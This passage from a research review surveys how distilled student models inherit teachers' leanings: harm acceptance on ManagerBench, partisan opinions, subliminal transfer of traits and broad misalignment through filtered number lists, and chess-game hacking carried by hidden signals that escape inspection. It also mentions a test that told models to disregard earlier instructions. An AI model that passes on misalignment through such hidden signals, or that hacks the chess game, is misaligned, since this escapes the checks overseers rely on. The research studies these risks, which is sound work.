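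The model that paraphrased the teacher's answers, Ministral-8B, also passed on its own leaning. Before distillation, it avoided harm only 14% of the time, less than the other two students. Qwen2.5-7B's harm avoidance rose by 23 points after training on the harm-avoiding teacher's original answers, but fell by 10 after training on Ministral's paraphrases of them. A developer who uses a second model to clean up a teacher's text may therefore pass that model's judgments on to the student.

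The leaning can also reach a student that isn't trained on its teacher's text. Tang and Yen tested this with on-policy distillation, in which Qwen2.5-7B and Granite wrote their own answers to the science questions and a Qwen teacher only scored them. The gap between students of the opposing teachers was about 7 points for Qwen2.5-7B and 9 for Granite, roughly a quarter of the teachers' difference, and had the same direction in all three runs for each student. Tang and Yen used a tenth of the main experiment's learning rate and didn't tune it, so the smaller gap doesn't show that training on scores passes on less of the leaning than training on text.

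Mixing teachers was more effective than rewriting. When half the answers came from the unaltered teacher and half from the harm-accepting one, Qwen2.5-7B avoided harm about as often as when all of them came from the unaltered teacher. Three quarters of the answers had to come from the unaltered teacher for the same to be true of Granite.

### Opinions passed on through exam questions

Liu and colleagues ran a similar test with opinions. They took 15 pairs of Llama-3.1-8B models from their opinion-mixture experiment, with the two models in each pair favouring opposite survey groups. In the pairs trained on party opinions, for example, one model gave the Democrats' answer on 70 to 77% of the questions where it matched either party, and the other did so on 22 to 26%.

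These teachers answered 5,000 questions from each of three collections without opinion questions. WinoGrande contains short language puzzles with two numbered options, MMLU contains exam questions with four lettered options, and GSM8K contains math problems that require a written solution. Unlike Tang and Yen, Liu and colleagues kept the teachers' wrong answers. Three students with one to three billion parameters learned from the teachers' answers to one collection at a time, then answered the survey questions.

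The table shows the average percentage-point gap in agreement between models on opposite sides. Covered questions are those from the teachers' opinion training. The brackets show how much of the teachers' gap the students kept.

| Model | Covered questions | Uncovered questions |
|---|---|---|
| Teachers | 62.8 | 29.2 |
| Student Llama-3.2-3B | 3.6 (6%) | 3.8 (13%) |
| Student Qwen3-1.7B | 1.5 (2%) | 1.0 (3%) |
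| Student OLMo-2-1B | 5.6 (9%) | 3.8 (13%) |

The average gap was small but positive for every student, task collection, training path and pair of survey groups, on both covered and uncovered questions. There were only 52 covered questions on religion, so changing one answer would move a student's score by about two points. In a separate test of the opinion training, changing the random seed typically moved scores by 1 to 8 points. A difference this small between two individual students could easily be chance, so the evidence for transfer is the consistency of the averages.

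Tang and Yen's student models kept much more of the difference between their teachers than Liu and colleagues' students did, perhaps because Tang and Yen trained theirs on written-out reasoning. On WinoGrande and MMLU, Liu and colleagues trained their students only on the label of the chosen option, which can convey little of a teacher's leaning. Neither study tested this explanation, and the students also differed in size.

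The students may also have inherited a preference for certain option numbers rather than for opinions. On WinoGrande, opposing teachers differed by up to 65 percentage points in how often they chose option 1. The survey answers were numbered too, and on 67% of the covered religion questions, one group's usual answer had the higher number. A student that learned to favour higher numbers would appear to agree with that group.

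Liu and colleagues point out that students also showed a gap after learning from MMLU, where the teachers chose each letter at similar rates, and from GSM8K, which has no options. Simply copying option numbers therefore does not adequately explain the gap. However, when the researchers reversed the order of the survey answers for their opinion-trained models, the models' apparent preferences mostly reversed too. The teachers had therefore partly learned to choose certain answer positions, and the students may have inherited some of that habit along with any opinion.

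### Which later training removes a leaning

Developers usually train a model further after distillation, which might remove a leaning they didn't intend. Tang and Yen tried three kinds of further training, each with 5,000 examples. The first was SFT on responses from PKU-SafeRLHF, a public safety dataset. The second was DPO on pairs of responses to the same prompts, with the safer response preferred. The third was DPO on pairs written in the style of ManagerBench. The table shows the percentage of the time that students of the unaltered and harm-accepting Qwen teachers avoided harm after this training.

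| Further training | Qwen2.5-7B, unaltered teacher | Qwen2.5-7B, harm-accepting teacher | Granite, unaltered teacher | Granite, harm-accepting teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.6 | 31.0 | 44.7 | 28.1 |
| Safety SFT | 3.1 | 3.5 | 7.6 | 4.1 |
| General safety DPO | 52.1 | 39.3 | 72.5 | 65.5 |
| ManagerBench-style DPO | 54.0 | 38.9 | 62.6 | 55.0 |

Both kinds of DPO made every student avoid harm more often, but students of the harm-accepting teacher still avoided it less often than students of the unaltered teacher. After general safety DPO, 88% of this difference remained for Qwen2.5-7B and 42% for Granite. A developer who saw the harm-accepting teacher's Granite student improve from 28% to 66% might conclude that the inherited tendency was gone, but the same training brought the unaltered teacher's student to 73%.

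Safety SFT almost eliminated the difference between the two versions of each student, but only because both now accepted harm nearly every time. It also raised their compliance with HarmBench requests to about 60%. Training on data labeled as safety data can evidently make these trade-offs worse.

Liu and colleagues found SFT more useful when the new data covered the same questions as the old preference. They started with eleven Llama models whose Democratic agreement scores ranged from 0 to 0.99, and retrained them on different mixtures of Democratic and Republican answers. A second round of SFT restored balance with a mixture between 40 and 60% Democratic, however partisan the model had been. DPO on an even mixture left the models close to their original preferences, and the most partisan ones needed a clear majority of opposing answers to reach balance.

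Preferences were hardest to remove when training combined DPO with GRPO. When GRPO came last, 4 of 11 Llama models, 5 of 11 Qwen models and 8 of 11 OLMo models did not reach balance under any final mixture. The same order had amplified the mixture least in the earlier experiment. Both results are evidence that the final GRPO stage changes the model little.

Models with equally balanced scores can also differ in how they were trained. Liu and colleagues told models to disregard earlier instructions and choose the opposing group's answer. Among models trained in two stages, this changed 58% of the relevant answers when the model had been neutral after both stages, but at most 7% when it had gone from partisan to neutral. Two students could therefore give similar verdicts in an ordinary test but respond very differently to pressure from a user.

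Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, also found that SFT does the most to set a model's values. They repeatedly tested Llama and Qwen models during training on 550 questions about topics such as immigration and abortion. Another model classified each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed.

Training Llama-3-3B on WildChat, a collection of users' conversations with GPT-3.5, raised its share of neutral answers on immigration by 38 percentage points. The share was close to its peak after 9% of the training. Training on Alpaca, a synthetic dataset, raised the share of neutral answers by one point and supportive answers by 15. Bhatia and colleagues think the neutrality probably comes from GPT-3.5, which tended to avoid taking sides. If so, Llama inherited it from a teacher model, but the comparison can't establish this because the two datasets differ in their prompts as well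 as their answers.

Preference optimization on a popular dataset usually changed these values less. Bhatia and colleagues explain that the preferred and rejected answers in such datasets often express almost the same values, so training on them does little to favour one value over another. But with one of their three algorithms, the share of supportive answers on climate change rose by 27 points. Preference optimization could also substantially change the model's values when the preferred and rejected answers clearly differed in values, as they did in a synthetic dataset.

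A model's leaning on edge cases is therefore likely to survive preference optimization if the preference data never contrasts two verdicts on similar cases. Even data with such contrasts may not remove it. Tang and Yen's ManagerBench-style pairs directly compared protecting people with pursuing a goal, yet the two versions of Qwen2.5-7B remained 15 points apart.

### The same average can hide different verdicts

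These experiments show that students can inherit a teacher's overall leaning, but they don't show that a student gives the same answer as its teacher on a given question. The harm-avoiding Qwen teacher avoided harm on 56.3% of questions, and its Qwen2.5-7B student did so on 58.7%. Those totals are compatible with the two models agreeing on anywhere from 15% to 98% of the questions. If their choices were unrelated, they would agree on about 51%.

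Tang and Yen compared answers question by question, but only between students. Because the two Qwen2.5-7B students of opposing Qwen teachers were 27.7 points apart, they must have disagreed on at least 27.7% of the questions. That figure doesn't show whether their teachers disagreed on the same questions.

Each student may have had its own ranking of how serious the dilemmas were, and inherited only a higher or lower tolerance for harm. This would be the reverse of Hinton and colleagues' experiment with the missing 3s, where the student learned the teacher's ranking but not its cutoff. Tang and Yen also moved one student's weights gradually towards those of its opposite. The rate of accepting harm rose gradually too, while a random change of the same size had no comparable effect. This gradual rise is consistent with a general shift in tolerance, but it would also occur if the student changed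 its verdicts on unrelated questions one at a time.

Tang and Yen had each model answer without random sampling, so the ManagerBench results also can't show whether a judgment is weak or firm. The results also depend on the instructions. Before distillation, Qwen2.5-7B avoided harm on 17% of questions when told to answer directly and 35% when told to reason first, while Granite's rate fell from 33% to 24%. A comparison of student and teacher would have to give both the same instructions.

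Suitable moral cases for an item-by-item comparison already exist. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) tests models on who is to blame in a set of scenarios, and varies the structure of the task without adding moral evidence. Human judges agreed on 66.1% of cases when they chose among five verdicts, and on 88.7% with coarser categories. Their disagreements clustered where two verdicts were close, which is where inheritance would be most informative. The study examines how stable each model's verdicts are, but does not test whether one model inherited them from another.

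*Structured Moral Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) trains a Llama model with three billion parameters on moral reasoning, using large Llama and Mistral models as teachers. The student's accuracy improved on three datasets. However, accuracy measures agreement with the dataset's answers, so a student could improve by disagreeing with its teacher.

A limited search found no study that compares a student with its own teacher, item by item, on ambiguous moral cases. The search didn't specifically target policy cases, so a study of those may exist. *How Far Can Foundation Models Be Distilled for Efficient Jet Tagging?* reports how student and teacher agree at different levels of the teacher's confidence, which a study of moral cases could also measure. A first version using ManagerBench would need no new training, because Tang and Yen stored every model's full responses. Someone could compare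 each student's choices with its teacher's on the 1,048 harm scenarios, then sample both models repeatedly on those where they differ.

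## Hidden signals between models that share their starting weights

In subliminal learning, a student model picks up its teacher's traits from unrelated text, such as lists of numbers. This usually depends on the two models sharing starting weights. Tang and Yen's students started from different weights than their teachers and learned from answers to real questions. Subliminal learning could affect any developer who trains a new version of a model on an older version's text, but most of the evidence concerns models' favourite animals, which are very different from verdicts on borderline cases.

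### From owls to numbers and back

In the main experiment of *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) used a system prompt (a standing instruction that comes before the conversation) to tell the teacher that it loved owls. The teacher then continued lists of numbers, and a filter removed any answer that contained anything else. Cloud and colleagues fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model, without the owl prompt, on the remaining lists. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) reports that this student chose owls as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than the baseline.

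A control student trained on numbers written without the prompt didn't show the same increase, so training on numbers doesn't create the preference by itself. Cloud and colleagues also searched the data for traces of the traits by inspecting many examples by hand and asking language models to classify them, but neither method reliably found any.

Another teacher had become broadly misaligned after training on insecure code. Students trained on its number lists became misaligned too, even though the team had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. In a more realistic version of the experiment, this teacher wrote out its reasoning on math problems, and the team kept only correct solutions with harmless reasoning. The student still gave misaligned answers to open questions, while students of well-behaved teachers did not. Misalignment resembles a judgment more than a liking for owls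 does, because it affects how a model responds to many kinds of request.

Most transfers between different base models failed. Training on numbers generated by GPT-4.1 nano passed its traits to another copy of GPT-4.1 nano but not to Qwen2.5. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o did influence each other, and Cloud and colleagues think this is because OpenAI trained both from the same saved weights. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, the version of the study published in *Nature*, widens the condition to base models that are the same or "behaviourally matched". A laboratory meets this condition when it builds several versions from one pretrained model, but a company distilling a competitor's model normally doesn't.

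### Why the starting weights matter

Suppose a model has only two weights, $a$ and $b$. Its preference for owls is $a+2b$, and its score for writing a 7 next is $-3a+b$. Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to its effect on the quantity being trained, so training the teacher to prefer owls raises $a$ by 1 and $b$ by 2. This changes the score for 7 by $-3+2=-1$. A student with the same starting weights then learns to imitate the lower score. This raises $a$ by 3 and lowers $b$ by 1, so the student's preference for owls rises by $3-2=1$.

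The link between owls and the 7 is negative, but it applies twice, once in the teacher's training and once in the student's, so the signs cancel and the student ends up liking owls more. A student with different weights may have a different link. If its score for 7 were $a+b$, imitating the teacher's drop would lower both weights by 1, and its liking for owls would fall by 3.

Cloud and colleagues prove a general theorem of this kind. Let $\Delta$ be the small change that training made to the teacher's weights, and let the matrix $J$ record how strongly each weight affects each output on the training text. The teacher's outputs then change by $J\Delta$. If the training penalty is half the squared difference between the two models' outputs, the student's first step is $\eta J^\top J\Delta$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. The inner product of the two updates, which is negative only when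 they point in broadly opposite directions, is

$$\Delta^\top\left(\eta J^\top J\Delta\right)=\eta\,\lVert J\Delta\rVert^2\ge 0.$$

The inner product of the student's step and the teacher's step is a squared length, so it can't be negative. This means the student's step can't point against the teacher's, whatever the training text is about. The inner product is zero only if the teacher's training left its outputs on that text unchanged.

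The theorem covers one sufficiently small step of gradient descent from shared starting weights. The derivation above also assumes that the teacher's weights moved only a little and that the student trains on the teacher's full outputs. Real students take many steps, usually on sampled tokens. A teacher whose preference for owls comes only from its system prompt has the same weights as the student at the start, so in that experiment there is no $\Delta$ for the student to follow. The theorem gives the direction of the effect but not its size.

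Even where the theorem applies, it doesn't rule out larger errors on individual verdicts. Suppose the teacher learned its verdicts on a hundred borderline requests in one gradient step. A small enough imitation step can't increase the student's total error on the hundred, but it can increase the error on any one of them if the total error on the others falls by at least as much.

Cloud and colleagues' student, a small digit classifier, learned to classify digits without ever seeing a handwritten digit or any of its teacher's outputs for the ten digit classes. Hinton and colleagues' student, by contrast, learned about 3s from its teacher's probabilities on other digits.

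### Where the signal is and what the student learns

Schrodi and colleagues traced the signal in number lists to divergence tokens, the tokens that would differ depending on which teacher wrote the list. Tang and Yen later looked for divergence tokens in their science answers. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports that excluding these tokens from training eliminated the effect. An earlier explanation was that certain tokens are entangled, so making "087" more likely also makes "owl" more likely. But Schrodi and colleagues still found transfer after removing entangled tokens from the data.

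Divergence tokens show where the signal is, but not how training on a few unusual numbers gives a student a preference for owls. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) propose an explanation in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers that researchers add to a model's internal activity to push its behaviour in some direction. Blank and colleagues calculated the teacher's vector as the average difference in activity with and without the animal prompt, and the student's vector as the average difference before and after training. The two vectors pointed in similar directions. The table shows the effects of adding or removing each one.

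| Intervention | Result |
|---|---|
| Replace the teacher's animal prompt with its vector | Students still acquire the preference |
| Keep the prompt but remove the vector | Students acquire almost none of it |
| Add the student's vector to the untrained model | The preference appears |
| Undo the student's change along its vector | Over half of the preference disappears |

The vector's effect also predicted which preferences would transfer. Blank and colleagues tested 16 animals. For four of them (raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs), adding the vector to the untrained Qwen model never produced the preference, and none of these four preferences passed to a student.

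This account explains how meaningless text can pass on a trait. Adding the vector makes a model talk about owls, but it also causes small, arbitrary changes in the numbers the model writes. The filter removes mentions of owls but leaves the changed numbers. A student that learns the vector to imitate those numbers acquires the liking for owls as a side effect. A model with different starting weights represents owls differently, so training on the same numbers doesn't teach it a vector that means owls.

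If a steering vector carried a teacher's judgments, it would probably carry some better than others. A vector for caution could make a model help less often across many requests, much as the misplaced bias in Hinton and colleagues' experiment affected every image that might be a 3. It's harder to see how one fixed vector could teach a student to write a proof of concept that crashes PHP but refuse to write one that takes over the server.

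Aden-Ali and colleagues (2026) propose a more general mechanism, log-linearity, in which a system prompt changes the log probability of each answer by roughly the product of two vectors, one for the prompt and one for the question and answer. Many ordinary answers that each fit a prompt slightly better than average could then add up to the same effect as the prompt itself.

*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) describes a test by Aden-Ali and colleagues that needed no text from a biased teacher. They selected the examples from existing preference data that agreed most with a prompted model, and students trained on those examples acquired the bias in the prompt. A developer who uses a model only to choose training examples could therefore pass on its biases, even if the model wrote none of the text.

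### The dispute over low-rank fine-tuning

Most experiments with open models change only a small part of the student. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes each original weight matrix $W_0$ and trains two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, whose product is added to it:

$$W=W_0+\frac{\alpha}{r}BA.$$

The rank $r$ limits how complicated the change can be, and $\alpha$ sets its size. For a 4,000 × 4,000 matrix, full fine-tuning trains 16 million numbers, while LoRA at rank 8 trains 64,000.

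Nief and colleagues argue that subliminal learning is an artifact of low-rank adaptation (LoRA). In Qwen2.5-7B, a preference for cats transferred best at rank 8, and a preference for eagles, owls or wolves at rank 64. Transfer weakened at lower and higher ranks and disappeared under full fine-tuning. They propose that a student could memorise how often each number occurs, but at some ranks it instead learns to associate the numbers with the animal.

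They also found that the preference depended heavily on the system prompt. The table shows how often, at rank 32, students of a wolf-loving teacher gave wolves as their answer. One prompt introduced the model as Qwen, one introduced it as ChatGPT, and one was empty.

| Prompt during training | Tested as Qwen | Tested as ChatGPT | Tested with an empty prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 50.4% | 19.9% | 12.9% |
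| ChatGPT | 0.7% | 95.7% | 13.0% |
| Empty | 2.3% | 18.8% | 16.0% |

A student could therefore pass a developer's tests and still show an inherited leaning when customers use a different system prompt. A leaning that appears strongly in the laboratory may also disappear in use.

Blank and colleagues also found that full fine-tuning didn't produce the animal preference in any of the three models they tested. However, they treat low rank as one of the conditions under which a student learns the teacher's vector strongly enough to show the preference. Fully fine-tuned students could still learn a steering vector, but more weakly and less consistently.

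The choice of optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes, also mattered. Blank and colleagues got the effect with adaptive optimizers such as Adam, which scale the step for each weight separately, but not with plain gradient descent. The failure with plain gradient descent is consistent with the theorem, which assumes that optimizer but guarantees only that the push towards the teacher isn't negative. Blank and colleagues found that a few weights with very large gradients overwhelmed this push. They mention that another group did get transfer with plain gradient descent after tuning the settings, but Blank and colleagues couldn't reproduce that result.

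Hu and colleagues provide evidence that LoRA isn't necessary. They show that, in theory, the number lists identify the prompt that produced them. The expected training loss under any candidate prompt equals a constant plus the KL divergence from the true prompt's answers, so the true prompt has the lowest loss. Their search method found a prompt naming the right animal in 18 of 20 attempts. It also worked on data that had no effect on students, which suggests that the data contained a signal ordinary training failed to pick up. When they trained only the embedding matrix, which turns each token into numbers, the preference appeared even in some models that had shown none with standard LoRA.

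"Artifact" therefore seems too strong a word, although the experiments show that the effect depends on how the developer trains the student. The absence of an animal preference under full fine-tuning also doesn't rule out small changes in borderline verdicts. If a weak vector raised the log odds of an answer by 0.4, the student would name an animal 7% of the time instead of 5%, which a test could easily miss, but it would give a borderline verdict 60% of the time instead of 50%. Nobody appears to have tested whether such changes occur.

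### Paraphrases and scores

Number lists are unusual training data, so Gisler and colleagues had the teacher paraphrase ordinary sentences. Both teacher and student were GPT-4.1 nano. The researchers instructed the teacher to love an animal in its system prompt, and to keep the meaning of each sentence unchanged in the task. They had a second model score every paraphrase for faithfulness from 0 to 1, and discarded those at 0.95 or below. They compared each student with one trained on paraphrases from a teacher without the animal prompt.

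When the sentences had nothing to do with animals, the students' preference for dolphins rose by 19.1 percentage points and for eagles by 11.1. Preferences for elephants and wolves rose by less than three points, and the result for owls could have been chance. Gisler and colleagues then had dolphin-loving and eagle-loving teachers paraphrase insults about their favourite animal, such as a sentence calling dolphins vicious bullies. The students' preferences still rose, by 18.1 points for dolphins and 12.8 for eagles. A check found that at most 0.3% of accepted paraphrases softened or reversed the insult.

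Developers often use models to rewrite documents. If verdicts transferred between models as preferences for animals sometimes do, a lenient model that faithfully rephrased a strict policy could make a student with the same starting weights more lenient. But Gisler and colleagues tested only animal preferences, and most of those transferred weakly or not at all.

Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, trained students without any text from a teacher. The students, Llama and Qwen models with one to two billion parameters, wrote lists of invented words or numbers. A judge, which was a copy of the student's starting model with a preferred animal, scored the lists, and GRPO made the higher-scoring ones more likely. For each student, they trained another that differed only in its judge's preferred animal.

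The transfer depends on how well the judge's scores match the student's tendencies. For each list $c$, let $d(c)$ be half the difference between the two judges' standardised scores, and let $k(c)$ be how much more likely the student would be to write that list if its preference moved towards the first animal. Kim and Choi show that, for the first training step, the difference between the two students depends on the covariance of $d$ and $k$. If the elephant judge favours lists that an elephant-loving student would write more often, the student moves towards elephants. If it favours unrelated lists, the student's preference does not shift systematically, even though the judge has a clear preference.

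Of 48 combinations of student, judge, type of list and pair of animals, two failed an initial check and 17 showed transfer at a 5% false-discovery rate. When Kim and Choi removed only the part of the scores on which the two judges differed, transfer disappeared. They didn't detect transfer with judges from the other model family.

The effects were small. A typical one changed the relative probability of the two animal names by about 7%, and in at least four of the 17 combinations the student's choice of animal barely changed. The scores came from the probability the judge gave to each list, which resembles on-policy distillation more than a judge that reads and grades an answer. With invented words, the signal wasn't completely hidden, because judges favoured lists whose letters overlapped with their animal's name.

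### A similar trait instead of the same one

Students don't always acquire their teacher's trait. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, Zhao and Zhong (2026) measured how training on a teacher with one favourite changed a student's probability of giving each of 30 possible answers. A teacher that favoured emerald could raise the student's probability of answering "green" more than that of "emerald". In 678 of 900 combinations of teacher and experimental setting, some other answer gained more than the teacher's favourite.

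The teacher's favourite came first in 222 of the 900 cases, compared with about 30 expected if the gains were random. When another answer came first, it was often closely related, such as a similar colour or a city in the same region. The hidden signal usually favours answers close to the teacher's favourite, but it doesn't reliably put that favourite first.

The training history of one student, whose teacher favored vermilion, shows how this happens. By step 50, the student's probabilities of naming red, crimson, scarlet and vermilion had all risen by similar amounts relative to a control student's. By the end of training, its probability of naming red was about 50,000 times the control's, but its probability of naming vermilion was only 1.2 times the control's.

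A borderline verdict often differs only slightly from verdicts on similar requests. A teacher that helps with proofs of concept but refuses complete attacks might leave its student more willing to help with security requests in general. The student would then pass a test of inheritance that asked only about proofs of concept, even though it had lost the teacher's distinction between those and complete attacks.

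Zhao and Zhong also gave teachers two favourite colours at once. When the two colours pushed the model's internal activity in opposing directions, 58% of pairs ended with one colour above the control student's level and the other below it, compared with 22% of pairs that pushed in similar directions. Edge cases involve considerations that pull in opposite directions, so a student might likewise pick up one consideration and lose the other, although liking two colours doesn't require a model to weigh one against the other.

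### Rules and skills instead of favourites

In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) tested whether hidden signals can carry something more complex than a preference. They trained teachers on three tasks and steered a fourth teacher towards cheating at chess, then trained students with the same starting weights on filtered text unrelated to the task.

| What the teacher had learned | Student before training | Student afterwards | Teacher |
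|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting a small random neural network (share of variance explained) | Almost no valid answers | 0.38 | 0.92 |
| Counting letters | 27.3% correct | 59.8% correct | 95.2% correct |
| Answering in French if the prompt contains a female name | No figure | 23.5% of such prompts | 95.5% of such prompts |
| Hacking a chess game it can't otherwise win | 10.9% of games | 58.3% of games | Nearly all games |

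The network experiment is the hardest test, because the student couldn't have learned an arbitrary function from pretraining. The student's score of 0.38 beats the best linear formula's 0.27, so it learned some of the function's nonlinear shape. Dubiński and colleagues then trained a steering vector directly on the task. The vector matched the student on ordinary test inputs, but when they shifted every input by 0.5, the vector's score fell to 0.11 and the student's only to 0.29. A fixed vector at one layer therefore doesn't capture everything the student learned, which weakens the earlier argument that hidden signals could carry only a general leaning.

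The French rule is the closest to a policy, since the student had to learn both a behaviour and when to use it. The student never answered in French when the prompt had a male name or no name, and it sometimes did so for female names the teacher hadn't seen in training. But even in its most likely responses, the student used French for fewer than a quarter of the prompts with female names, while the teacher used it for almost all of them.

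Results depended heavily on whether students trained on the teacher's probabilities or on sampled tokens. The network experiment worked only with probabilities, and the score with sampled tokens was zero. For the French rule, training on probabilities took 90,000 number lists. With sampled tokens, the student trained on 4.5 million lists and reached 17.0% at one point, but ended at 8.5%. *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026) points out that even simple preferences usually take tens of thousands of examples. Shared starting weights mattered here too. A Nemotron student, which started from different weights, didn't improve when trained on the letter-counting teacher's answers.

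### A preference or just a prominent idea

A student that names cats as its favourite animal may have learned to like cats, or it may just give "cat" as the answer to any question about animals. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues, 2026) tested this by training students on numbers from teachers that either loved or hated cats. The table shows how often the students answered with a cat.

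| Student | "What animal do you love?" | "What animal do you hate?" |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 8% | 0% |
| Teacher loves cats | 42% | 0% |
| Teacher hates cats | 39% | 20% |

Students of both teachers named cats as an animal they loved at almost the same rate. The 20% in the last row is an average over three students, one of which named a cat 60% of the time while the other two almost never did. With colours, however, students named crimson as their favourite in 65% of answers when the teacher loved it and in 3% when the teacher hated it. So students sometimes acquire the teacher's attitude towards a subject, and sometimes only its focus on that subject.

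Kim and Choi found a similar pattern in their judges. Replacing "You love" with "You hate" in the judge's prompt left its preference for larger or smaller numbers mostly unchanged. Of six combinations they retested, five showed transfer when the prompt said the judge loved the animal, three when it said the judge hated the animal, and two when it only mentioned the animal. When they gave two judges the same pair of animals and reversed only which one each judge was prompted to like, the part of the scores that depended on the animals shrank to a fifth or less of its original size.

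A model's response to a borderline request depends on its attitude to the subject. Software exploits may be equally prominent in the thinking of a strict teacher and a lenient one, so a student that picked up only the subject would not learn when to help. The experiments with misaligned teachers and chess hacking are better evidence that behaviour itself can transfer, but both concern a general tendency that the teacher shows in many situations.

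A favourite animal can therefore stand in for a general leaning, such as being more or less willing to help, but not for a rule that separates similar cases. Even for a general leaning, the test must also include a teacher with the opposite leaning. The French rule is closer to a rule that separates similar cases, but its condition is clear-cut and its teacher followed it almost every time. A teacher that moved from helping 55% of the time to helping 60% would have changed much less. In the derivation above, the student's step is proportional to the teacher's change, so the student would also change much less. It would still agree with its teacher on most borderline requests, because both began with the same weights and so the same verdicts.

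## When the student is more capable than its teacher

In weak-to-strong training, a stronger model learns from a weaker model's labels. The developer doesn't want the student to copy its teacher faithfully, because it would then repeat the teacher's mistakes.

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) used this setup to study a problem they expect people to face when supervising models that know more than their supervisors. A small language model stood in for the human supervisors. The team trained it on the correct answers for half of a dataset, had it label the other half, and fine-tuned a larger model on those labels. They also trained a copy of the larger model on correct answers to see how well it could do. All the language models belonged to the GPT-4 family, and pretraining the largest took about ten million times as much computing power as pretraining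 the smallest.

Their main measure is the performance gap recovered (PGR):

$$\text{PGR}=\frac{\text{student's accuracy}-\text{teacher's accuracy}}{\text{accuracy with correct labels}-\text{teacher's accuracy}}.$$

In a side experiment with photographs, the teacher got 56.6% right, and the student trained on the teacher's labels got 64.2% right. When trained on correct labels instead, the same student got 74.9% right. Training on the teacher's labels therefore recovered 7.6 of the 18.3 points between the teacher's score and the student's score with correct labels, a PGR of 41.5%.

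The largest students often recovered more than half of the gap on 22 sets of yes-or-no language questions. On chess puzzles, students recovered almost none of the gap with the smallest teachers but could recover more than 40% when teacher and student were close in size. Students did worst at predicting which of two ChatGPT responses a human rater had preferred, where they usually recovered only about 10%.

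Four of the 22 language datasets come from ETHICS, a collection of moral judgments, and one of the four is about whether an excuse is valid. Burns and colleagues hid the dataset names in their results, so readers can't tell how students did on the moral questions. The ChatGPT comparisons are closer to edge cases, because the "correct" answer is just a rater's preference. The team lists the poor result on these comparisons as an open question.

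### Which of the teacher's mistakes the student repeats

Burns and colleagues found that students often agreed with their teachers on more questions than the teachers got right. If a teacher is right on 70% of the questions and the student agrees with it on 80%, the student must be repeating the teacher's mistakes on at least 10% of the questions.

Larger students repeated fewer of these mistakes than smaller ones, even though they had more capacity to copy them. Longer training led students to repeat more of them. When the student was much larger than its teacher, its accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the training data. Stopping at peak accuracy would have raised PGR on the language tasks by about 15 percentage points, but finding the peak requires the correct answers. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) also warns, on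 theoretical grounds, against training too long on weak labels. The number of borderline verdicts a strong student adopts from its teacher may therefore depend on when the developer stops training.

A strong student may also be more likely to inherit its teacher's edge-case verdicts if they follow a pattern. In a test with science questions, Burns and colleagues gave students two kinds of labels with the same accuracy. Some came from a teacher that used a subset of the student's own features. The student could learn exactly how that teacher went wrong, and it ended up little better than the teacher. The other labels contained random mistakes, and the student became much more accurate than its labels. A teacher that refuses every request containing the word "exploit" would presumably pass on that habit, while a strong student might ignore verdicts that vary for no discernible reason.

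To reduce copying, the team added a term to the loss that rewards the student for confidence in its own answers, even when they contradict the teacher's. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, the term raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. The student agreed with the teacher less often, mainly because it repeated fewer of the teacher's mistakes. When the two models were close in size, the term slightly hurt performance.

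### Unfamiliar data and questions of value

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) used the same setup with 12 pairs of open models on 15 language tasks. It analyzes the gains in terms of complementary knowledge. A student with 60% accuracy can reach 75% with a teacher that has only 70%, provided each gets some questions right that the other gets wrong.

In the original experiments, the teacher labelled the same kind of data it had learned from. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues, 2025) examined what happens when the data is unfamiliar to the teacher. When a teacher trained on ordinary photographs labelled corrupted ones, the student was less accurate than the teacher for 11 of 19 types of corruption. The table shows some of the paper's other results as percentages of correct answers, except in the last row,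 which shows how often GPT-4o preferred the model's responses.

| Data the teacher labelled | Teacher | Student | Student with confidence term | Student with correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar photographs | 54.9 | 66.8 | 68.3 | 74.5 |
| Wildlife photographs from new cameras | 43.8 | 46.8 | 48.0 | 94.8 |
| Satellite images from another period | 26.2 | 25.7 | 24.8 | 59.7 |
| Reviews by new reviewers (Llama models) | 68.2 | 68.6 | 68.2 | 72.2 |
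| Harmlessness comparisons, after training on helpfulness | 59.8 | 61.4 | Not tested | 67.0 |

The confidence term helped on the wildlife photographs, but it made the student worse on the satellite images and cancelled the student's small gain on the reviews. A student's confidence is evidently a poor guide when the inputs are unfamiliar to both models.

The harmlessness test comes closest to a value judgment. The teacher had learned which of two responses people found more helpful, and then had to label which was less harmful. Its student recovered 22% of the gap.

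Jeon and colleagues raised the last figure from 61.4% to 64.0% by using three teachers and letting the student learn how much weight to give each. To keep the student from giving too much weight to the teacher whose outputs already matched its own, they first trained it on examples where all the teachers agreed. On image tasks with correct answers, the student then usually gave the most weight to the most accurate teacher. In edge cases, no teacher can be shown to be the most accurate, and the student might give the most weight to the one whose judgments are already closest to its own.

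*When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) trains both teacher and student on one set of human preferences and tests them on another, and warns that tests on data that matches the training data may overstate how well a student has been aligned. Transfer also depends on the type of value. *Generalizing Trust* (2025) found that fairness and robustness passed to the student better when both models trained with an extra term encouraging them, but found no such transfer for privacy.

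### When disagreement is a gain

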